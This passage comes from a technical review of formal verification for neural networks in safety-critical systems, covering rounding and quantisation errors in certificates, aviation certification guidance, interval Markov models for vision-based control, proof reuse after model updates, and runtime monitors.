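$$\hat m(x') \;\ge\; m(x') - E_\varepsilon \;\ge\; m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat m(x) - E_0 - L\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon.$$

The argument goes from the program to the exact network at $x'$, uses the network's Lipschitz constant to get from $x'$ to $x$, and then returns to the program at $x$. The image is robust if the last expression is positive. This is a form of the margin rule that allows for rounding at both points. In the example with a spare margin of 0.5, the certificate still holds if the two rounding bounds are 0.1 each, but not if they are 0.3 each.

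The bounds come from following the error through the layers. If $D_{k-1}$ bounds the error entering layer $k$, the error leaving it is at most

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the most that the layer can magnify an incoming error and $\beta_k$ is the new rounding error it adds. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$ in every layer, the bound after ten layers is about 0.001. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format, since the error formulas would then fail.

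The error bound for each sum holds for any order of addition, so a certificate requires knowing the number format but not the order. The machine-checked version of the proof covers only one fixed order and ignores fused operators and the special arithmetic of AI accelerators. The certifier is an unverified Python program.

Accounting for rounding reduces the number of inputs that the method can certify. The certified share of test inputs fell by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on five of Murray's six main test networks, and from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent on the sixth, which was tested on photographs. Murray recovered part of the loss by also running each network in double precision and replacing some worst-case figures with measurements. This raised the share for the photographs to 33.0 per cent and reduced the loss on the other five networks to at most 1.5 points.

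A classifier of handwritten characters with the same architecture lost only 1.2 points, so network size doesn't explain the poor result on photographs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, while the term $L\varepsilon$ grows with the certified distance. The Euclidean norm of the photographs is about 207 times the certified distance, compared with only 35 times for the handwritten characters, so rounding takes up far more of the available margin for photographs.

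Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knew of for proving such properties in floating point at this size. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and that the tool certified. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, has two standard versions.

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, single precision |
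|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these build up across the network's width and depth. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the margin and took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU.

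The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN had to certify a smaller set of inputs around each image, and its single-precision figures come from a modified version that undercounts rounding, which was used because the original certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. But all the networks were trained in a way designed for Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray's method.

Researchers also disagree about whether ERAN's methods are sound for floating-point execution. Murray counts them as sound, but they were among the methods that failed tests by Szász and colleagues, who found that they did not cover all precisions or all orders of operations. Anyone who relies on such a tool has to find out which precisions and orders its guarantee covers.

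### Quantised networks

Quantisation replaces a network's numbers with small integers, usually 8-bit, multiplied by a scale factor. This saves memory and time, but an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the rounding is much coarser than in single precision.

Suppose the braking classifier's margin for "brake" over "keep speed" is

$$0.54x_1 + 0.54x_2 - 1.06x_3,$$

with every input between 0 and 1. When all three inputs are 1, the margin is 0.02 and the car brakes. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.5, 0.5 and $-1.1$. The margin becomes $-0.1$, and the car keeps its speed. A verifier could have correctly proved that the original network brakes here, and the proof would say nothing about the quantised one.

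One solution is to verify the integer network directly. Integers remove some of the difficulties described above, because adding them in a different order gives the same result as long as no sum overflows. But verifiers for real numbers don't model integer rounding or overflow, so Cordeiro and colleagues list other techniques:

- A bit-vector solver represents each integer by its bits and each operation as the processor performs it, including overflow.
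- Integer linear programming describes the network by linear inequalities over unknowns that must be whole numbers.
- For some networks with only two possible values, $+1$ and $-1$, a solver for Boolean formulas is enough. A neuron in such a network counts how many inputs match their weights and compares the count with a threshold.

A proof obtained this way applies to the integer program with no added margin for rounding error, provided that the solver rounds and handles overflow as the hardware does.

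The alternative is to keep the proof about the original network and bound how much the quantised network differs from it. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 changes each weight by at most 0.05, so in the example it can change the margin by at most 0.15. If the verifier had proved a margin above 0.15 for the original, the quantised network would also brake. For networks with several layers, *differential verification* analyses both versions together and bounds the difference between their outputs over a region of inputs. Murray points out that these methods assume exact arithmetic in both networks, so any further rounding in the quantised program needs its own bound.

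Engineers often measure the difference instead of proving a bound. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* does this for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. The designer required an $R^2$ of at least 0.83, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain. The trained network achieved 0.841. The researchers calculated from the 0.011 margin that the implementation could change any single estimate by up to 0.008 without breaking the requirement. They then compared the outputs in several number formats on 4,288 samples.

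| Number format | Largest change in an estimate |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 |

The first four formats pass this test, but the limit is too loose because its formula uses the network's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose one estimate is 0.1 too high and another is 0.1 too low, so the average signed error is zero. If the implementation moves each estimate another 0.01 away from the true value, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.0121, but the formula gives a rise of only 0.0001.

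The worst case depends on the average absolute error, and using that error in the formula lowers the limit to about 0.003. 16-bit floating point is right at that limit, while 14-bit and 16-bit integers still pass. Calculating $R^2$ directly from the implementation's outputs would show which formats pass on this data set. None of these measurements proves anything about inputs outside the sample, and the paper leaves a sound bound to future research.

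### Compiling the network

To run on an aircraft's computer, a network usually becomes C code, which a compiler turns into machine instructions. The compiler can change the arithmetic without changing the order of operations. For example, it can use the *fused multiply-add* that many processors offer, which computes $xy+z$ and rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, $1.01 \times 1.01$ is 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 gives 0. The fused instruction subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0001. The second answer is more accurate, but it differs from the one the original program would produce.

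Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. They required a later version of the weight estimator, running on the aircraft's computer, to match the trained model's output bit for bit on every test sample. Four of five single-precision builds met the requirement. The fifth failed because it used fused multiply-adds, and a build from the same compiler passed in a strict mode that turns them off.

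Two of the successful builds used CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code specifies. One build was optimised for size and the other for speed, and both matched the trained model. This proof removes the compiler as a source of error, but it covers only the step from C to machine instructions.

Translating the exported network to C needs other evidence. Valot and colleagues rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, and inspected the result against the ONNX file. Scade's code generator is qualified under aviation rules, so they did not have to test its output line by line. They stored the weights in a separate file, and the aircraft's computer verifies the file's checksum at startup.

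They also changed the network, replacing some of its functions with simpler ones that keep every value between 0 and 1. They could then prove with range calculations that no intermediate value exceeds the limits of its number format. They note that this change can reduce accuracy and may require further training. A proof about the originally trained network would not cover the modified one.

The test set contained 2,110 samples. Agreement on that many independent inputs would normally show only that two programs differ on at most about 0.14 per cent of similar inputs. It is stronger evidence here because a different rounding rule or order of addition would change the last bits of many outputs, so the difference would probably show up within a few dozen samples. The comparison is less likely to detect faults that occur only on unusual inputs.

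The same paper requires that changing every input by the smallest representable amount never change the output by 0.001 or more. The requirement covers all inputs, but the evidence for it is a statistical estimate from samples, so it remains unproved.

A more direct approach is to run a software verifier on the finished C code, including all its rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues report that such tools have difficulty handling the size and complexity of neural-network code. Murray cites a benchmark with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of its problems.

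### What aviation guidance requires

Aviation authorities treat the trained model and the implemented one as separate objects that both need evidence. In the first half of the W-shaped process, a team designs, trains and verifies the model. In the second half, it implements the model on the target computer and verifies it again. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by the company Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), already listed implementation and the verification of the implemented model as separate steps.

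The main requirements appear in EASA's concept paper on machine learning and in a draft industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* explains what they ask for:

- a description of the trained model that defines every operation and how the operations fit together, without ambiguity;
- an implementation that follows the existing rules for airborne software;
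- evidence that the implemented model reproduces the trained one closely enough to keep the properties already verified.

A team that can't provide the last kind of evidence has to repeat its verification on the target computer. The paper describes four levels of detail at which the two models can match. The first and least detailed is a mathematical formula. The second adds number formats and overflow, the third fixes the order of every operation, and the fourth also specifies how the hardware carries out each operation, including fused instructions and rounding. Matching at a more detailed level allows fewer differences but ties the model to particular equipment.

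The guidance does not require a mathematical proof of this match. The paper notes that EASA's objective limits the check to the test set, and suggests this may not be enough. Both documents exclude the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, are still writing the standard. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At the time, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026.

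EASA's guidance is changing too. An EASA conference paper (2026) lists a second issue of the concept paper from March 2024 and a proposed third issue from June 2026. The third issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, according to an EASA notice (2026) that invited comments until 12 August. A separate EASA proposal from November 2025 would turn the EU AI Act's requirements into detailed specifications for aviation.

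### Is rounding negligible?

Many engineers would consider single-precision rounding too small to matter, and the measurements mostly support them. In the helicopter estimator, rounding changed the output by less than one part in a million, thousands of times smaller than even the stricter limit. Murray's attacks found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard distances. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6 per cent difference in accuracy between platforms, but that figure includes the effects of camera noise and image processing as well as arithmetic.

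How much rounding matters also depends on the type of constraint. Rounding can change a decision only when the margin is smaller than the rounding error. If margins are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 and the error is at most $10^{-6}$, about one decision in a million could change. A controller that makes ten decisions a second would meet such a case roughly once every 28 hours, and the two actions would then have almost equal scores. Changes this rare hardly matter for a 1 per cent limit on collisions.

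It matters more for a constraint on every input, such as "always brake for an obstacle". A verifier may prove that the score for "brake" is always higher without establishing by how much, and an arbitrarily small margin gives no protection against rounding. Good test results don't show that the errors are small everywhere, and Murray's altered networks are a counterexample. A company that buys a network from an outside supplier can't rule out weights altered in this way by checking accuracy or running an ordinary verifier.

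There is therefore a strong case for a proof wherever one is practical. For small networks in single precision, Murray's bound takes milliseconds per input and applying it usually loses few certificates, so there is little reason to assume that rounding is negligible instead of calculating a bound on it. A team that uses a different verifier can require a verified margin larger than a proven rounding bound, or fix the order of operations and make the verifier follow the same order.

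In 16-bit floating point, which is common for large models, neither Murray's method nor ERAN certified any inputs. Engineers who deploy a network in such a format have to rely on tests of the actual program on its deployment hardware, and those tests support claims only about inputs similar to those tested.

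## New environments and later changes to the model

A program can compute exactly what the verifier analysed and still violate its constraint, because the proof assumes a particular environment. Suppose a car's camera misses an obstacle in 1 frame out of 100, independently each time, and the car has five frames in which to react. It hits the obstacle with probability $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. If fog raises the miss rate to one in two, the probability is $0.5^5$, about 3 per cent. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and leaves the car only one frame, the probability is 1 per cent even in clear weather. In a town where people step into the road ten times as often, collisions per trip also rise tenfold. These three cases change the sensor's error rate, the starting state and the environment's own probabilities, respectively, while the network stays the same.

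*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes two ways an earlier verification result can stop applying as engineers improve a driving system. The system may encounter inputs outside the range the verifier checked, or the engineers may fine-tune the network. Dealing with new surroundings mainly requires new data, while dealing with a changed network mainly requires more computation.

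### Interval Markov models

An interval Markov model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The model checker uses the worst probabilities within those ranges for which the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. A constraint that holds in this worst case holds for every Markov model within the ranges.

In the lane-change chain, let $p$ be the probability that a car still in its lane at the same speed stays that way for another step. The car then misses its three-step deadline with probability $0.0147p + 0.02p^2$, which must be below 0.01. The single estimate from eight recorded steps, $p = 0.125$, gives 0.002 and passes. An interval model also includes the upper 95 per cent limit, $p = 0.47$, which gives 0.011 and fails. The constraint may still be true, but eight steps are too few to prove it.

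Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use interval models for systems that steer by camera. A vision network estimates the system's position from an image, a controller picks an action from the estimate, and the system moves. They assume that the controller and the motion are known exactly, so all the randomness comes from the environment's effect on the images. They build and check the model in four steps:

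1. Divide the possible positions into tiles, collect many images in each tile, and sort the network's estimates into bins.
2. For each tile and bin, compute a confidence interval for the probability that an estimate falls in the bin.
3. Work out which tiles the system could reach next. A tile contains many exact positions, so there may be several, and the model leaves the choice open.
4. Compute the lowest probability of satisfying the constraint, over all the open choices and all the probabilities in the intervals.

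The lowest probability of success is $1-\beta$. The intervals are meant to contain all the true probabilities with confidence $1-\alpha$. If they do, the system fails with probability at most $\beta$.

As printed, the procedure doesn't quite achieve this confidence. It divides $\alpha$ among the bins within a tile but not among the tiles, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 576 tiles, as many as 29 tiles could have a wrong interval on average. It also creates intervals only for bins that received at least one estimate. An error that never occurred in 200 images therefore gets probability zero, although its true probability could be as high as 1.8 per cent. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tiles as well and giving every bin an interval would fix both problems but would widen the intervals.

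### One transition by hand

Peper and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which has at least the stated coverage for any sample size. Its ends are percentiles of beta distributions. If the vision network puts the car in the right bin in 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.824, the 2.5th percentile of Beta(90, 11), to 0.951, the 97.5th percentile of Beta(91, 10).

Before any data from a new environment, the method treats every value of the unknown success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the belief about this probability follows Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$). The share of this belief that lies inside the old interval is the probability that the old model still covers the new environment.

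| Successes in the new environment | Share of belief between 0.824 and 0.951 |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.97 |
| 88 of 100 | 0.92 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 70 of 100 | below 0.001 |

With 70 successes, the environment has almost certainly changed. The success rate is the same as before if there are 9 successes out of 10, and the low figure is due only to the shortage of data.

A real tile has several bins, and the new probabilities must all lie inside their bins' intervals at once. Peper and colleagues therefore use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For each tile, they draw random sets of probabilities from it and count how many fit. They report the median result as $1-\gamma$.

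In plain words, the nested guarantee is: we believe with probability $1-\gamma$ that the new system is one that the model covers, and every system that the model covers satisfies the constraint with probability at least $1-\beta$. If these figures are 0.95 and 0.99, a run in the new environment succeeds with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$. (The theorem as printed names the old system, but its proof concerns the new one.)

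The confidence level $\alpha$ doesn't appear in this guarantee, because it no longer matters whether the intervals contained the *old* system. However, a smaller $\alpha$ still widens the intervals, which makes it easier for a new environment to fall inside them but weakens the bound on failure. Peper and colleagues observed this trade-off in both of their case studies.

### The two case studies

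In one study, a simulated agent must cross a 12-by-12 area and get within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps, without hitting the walls behind the waypoint. The agent knows its own position but sees the waypoint with a random error. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and $\alpha = 0.05$, the model checker proved a success probability of at least 0.69 from the far corner and at least 0.84 from a point near the waypoint.

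The true probability is much higher, since the agent succeeded in every one of 4,000 fresh runs. The bound is so low partly because only about a fifth of the model's transitions also occur in the real system. Smaller tiles help. In a separate test, the proven probability rose from 0.036 with tiles one unit wide to 0.9998 with half-unit tiles. (The paper gives no starting position for this test, so these two figures can be compared only with each other.)

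Peper and colleagues then checked the model against data from other environments. In four data sets from the unchanged environment, $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78. It was 0.0000 in all ten environments with a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units added to the estimates. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 therefore separates the two groups.

This was an easy test, however. Even with the smallest of the ten shifts, the agent failed in half its runs, so a few ordinary trials would have revealed the problem. Peper and colleagues left out all smaller shifts because they couldn't label them conclusively as inside or outside the model. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a change that raises the failure rate from, say, 1 to 5 per cent.

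The other study uses the car with a weak engine that has to rock its way out of a valley, now with a vision network that estimates its position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 images for each. From the two reported starting states, the car provably reaches the goal within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991. But in one of them the car is already on the final slope at top speed, about four steps from the goal, and the other is similar. The proof therefore doesn't cover the hard part of the task, which is building up momentum from the valley floor. The validation runs had the same image noise as the training data, so this study doesn't test a changed environment.

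### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires the new system to lie inside the intervals in *every* tile, which a median of the per-tile probabilities can't show. Suppose the new data cover 100 tiles, and half of them have a probability of 0.78 or less. The beliefs about different tiles are independent, so the probability that the system is inside all 100 intervals is at most $0.78^{50}$, about four in a million. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would lower the minimum, and they state the theorem for their most conservative method. The reported values of $1-\gamma$ are useful for comparing environments, but they are not the probability in the guarantee. The proof doesn't cover a new system that lies outside some of the intervals, though such a system may still be safe.

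The model also treats the error in each image as independent of the others. Suppose the vision network is wrong in 10 per cent of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If they all come from fog that lasts for a whole trip, the car gets five wrong estimates in a row on 10 per cent of its trips. The counts in each tile could be the same in both cases, so the validation step wouldn't reveal the difference.

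It also wouldn't reveal a change in how the car moves, because it compares only position estimates. A wet road can double a car's stopping distance without affecting what the camera sees. The tiles also have to be suitable, because a single interval can't describe both ends of a tile if the network makes more mistakes at one end than at the other. And the method calculates the next tiles using only the corners of each tile and bin, so if a neural controller pushes the car left at every corner but right somewhere in between, the model can miss the push to the right. In tests, the models covered all the real runs, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

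### Reusing a proof after the network changes

After deployment, engineers fine-tune networks, prune them by setting some weights to zero, or replace them with a newer checkpoint. Each change produces a different function, and the old proof doesn't apply to it. But the old and new networks often behave alike, so reusing parts of the old proof can make it faster to verify the new network.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reuse the part of a proof that covers the later layers after a network is updated. Suppose a hidden neuron computes $5x_1 + 5x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 0.1 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.4, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The verifier has already shown that the rest of the network gives the right answer whenever this value is between 1 and 3, a range called a template. If an update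 changes the weight on $x_1$ from 5 to 6, the value lies between 1.5 and 2.6, which is still inside the template, so the verifier can stop there. If the later layers have changed too, the tool first adjusts the template to fit them, which is worthwhile when it can use the template for many inputs.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the way a complete verifier split the original problem into cases when verifying an updated network. A typical split separates the inputs that switch a particular neuron on from those that switch it off. In the paper's small example, the original proof takes nine calculations, four on problems that turn out to need splitting and five on the final cases. For the updated network, the paper's tool, IVAN, starts with the final cases and removes a split that had hardly helped, which leaves three calculations.

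Reusing only the list of cases from the old proof is safe because the cases cover every input whatever the weights are, and the verifier proves each one again for the new network. A poor list can make verification slower but can't lead to a false proof.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. The paper tests Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks. The table compares each method with an ordinary verifier that starts from scratch.

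| Method | Change to the network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Quantised | Median 1.55, at most 4.1 |
| Templates | Pruned by 10 to 90 per cent | Median 1.48, at most 2.8 |
| IVAN | Quantised image classifiers | Mean 2.4, at most 43 |
| IVAN | Quantised collision-avoidance networks | Mean 3.8 |
| IVAN | Every weight changed at random by 2 per cent | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| IVAN | Every weight changed at random by 10 per cent | 0.57 to 1.05 |
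| Olive, greedy version | Quantised or pruned | 1.75 to 34.9, depending on the network |

The gains are largest on hard problems. In IVAN's best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Olive's advantage over IVAN comes almost entirely from networks that violate the property, since one counterexample is enough to prove a violation, whereas a proof that the property holds has to cover every case. That advantage is still useful after an update, when an engineer first wants to know whether the change broke anything.

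Reusing old results can also slow verification down. After a random change of 10 per cent, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) warns that after a large modification its method can inherit few old results and may need more searching. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that careless use of templates can slow verification even when the network stays the same and only the queries change. Their tool predicts where templates will help and uses them only there, which made it 1.3 times as fast on average as an existing template method.

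The measured gain from reuse also depends on the baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the competition winner α,β-CROWN was only 0.98 to 2.28 times as fast as the plain baseline. α,β-CROWN normally relies on a GPU, but their description of the test machine lists only processors and memory. A team that runs α,β-CROWN on a GPU may gain less from reuse than the table suggests.

### When a full new check is needed

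For one kind of update, a short calculation can replace the verifier. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights of the last layer. Let $m$ be the margin by which the old proof succeeded, $\eta$ the greatest length of the vector of values entering the last layer, and $c$ the vector that picks out the scores to compare. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the old list of cases still works if the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, is at most

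$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lVert c \rVert\,\eta}.$$

For a comparison of two scores, $\lVert c \rVert = \sqrt 2$. With $m = 0.5$ and $\eta = 10$, the limit is about 0.035. If the layer has 1,000 weights, each could change by about 0.001. This limit applies the margin rule to a change in the weights, and fine-tuning can easily exceed it.

Beyond that limit, every case needs a new proof, and the old list of cases can only save time. The list is useless if the update adds or removes neurons, because its splits refer to particular neurons in a particular architecture. A much later checkpoint may have the same architecture but weights so different that a fresh start is faster. Running both approaches in parallel avoids having to guess which is faster. Some tools reuse facts that depend on the weights. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), for example,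 stores combinations of neuron states that can't occur together. This helps with related queries about one network, but after retraining, a stored combination may become possible.

Changes outside the network also require a new check of whatever they affect. In Peper and colleagues' method, a new controller changes where the system goes but not the images the vision network receives in a given state, so the intervals remain valid and engineers need to repeat only the later steps. A new vision network invalidates the intervals, but if the environment is unchanged, engineers can recompute them by running the new network on the stored images.

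### Checking the assumptions during operation

A running system can check whether what happens matches what its proof assumed. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, which turns the model behind a proof into a test that a computer can evaluate at every control step. The test is a formula over measured values, such as the speed before and after the step. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the model allows any step that passes the test.

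A monitor can check the controller's action before it takes effect. When a neural network outputs an acceleration, the monitor compares it with the limits in the proof and, if it is outside them, substitutes a fallback action such as emergency braking. The network's design doesn't matter, because the monitor uses only its output, and the proof continues to apply as long as its physical assumptions hold.

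Marzari and colleagues describe shields and safety certificates, related methods that modify or reject a learned policy's unsafe actions. They note that researchers have mostly demonstrated shields in small, discrete tasks. A certificate that is itself a neural network also has to be verified.

A monitor can detect a violation of an assumption about the physical world only after it has happened. Suppose a proof assumes that a car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared or more. If the car brakes while travelling at 20 metres per second, it should slow by at least 0.6 metres per second in the first tenth of a second. If it slows by only 0.2, the road is slippery, and the monitor raises the alarm almost at once. But the car now needs 100 metres to stop instead of 33. If there is a stationary truck 40 metres ahead, the car will hit it at about 15 metres per second, even if the monitor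 reacts immediately.

Assumptions about probabilities take longer to check, because no single step can violate them. If the vision network's success rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent, for example, the estimated probability that the rate is within the old interval is still about 0.11 after seven successes in ten images, and the car may have driven some distance by then. Counting successes also requires knowing the car's true position. Peper and colleagues had this in their simulations, but a car on the road would need a second, more reliable sensor. Wang and colleagues' monitor for language-model agents predicts violations from a learned Markov chain, so its warnings become unreliable if a new environment makes the chain wrong.

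Delgrange calls training first and verifying afterwards brittle in changing environments. Under the proposal to keep updating a model's error estimates, the verifier would also trigger more data collection or reject a risky policy update when the safety margin becomes too small. Delgrange suggests building on *safe policy improvement*, which keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is no worse than the old one under all of them. This resembles an interval model, but a policy that is no worse than the old one may still violate a trust constraint. Existing methods of this kind also need a lot of data and don't scale to large problems.

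An alarm alerts the operator that the proof no longer applies and can trigger a fallback, but restoring the proof takes new data, a new model and a new check. Until then, safety depends on the fallback, which needs its own proof under weaker assumptions. For the car on the slippery road, that means assuming braking of only 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car would always have to keep 100 metres clear ahead, even on dry roads, because it can detect a slippery road only by braking.
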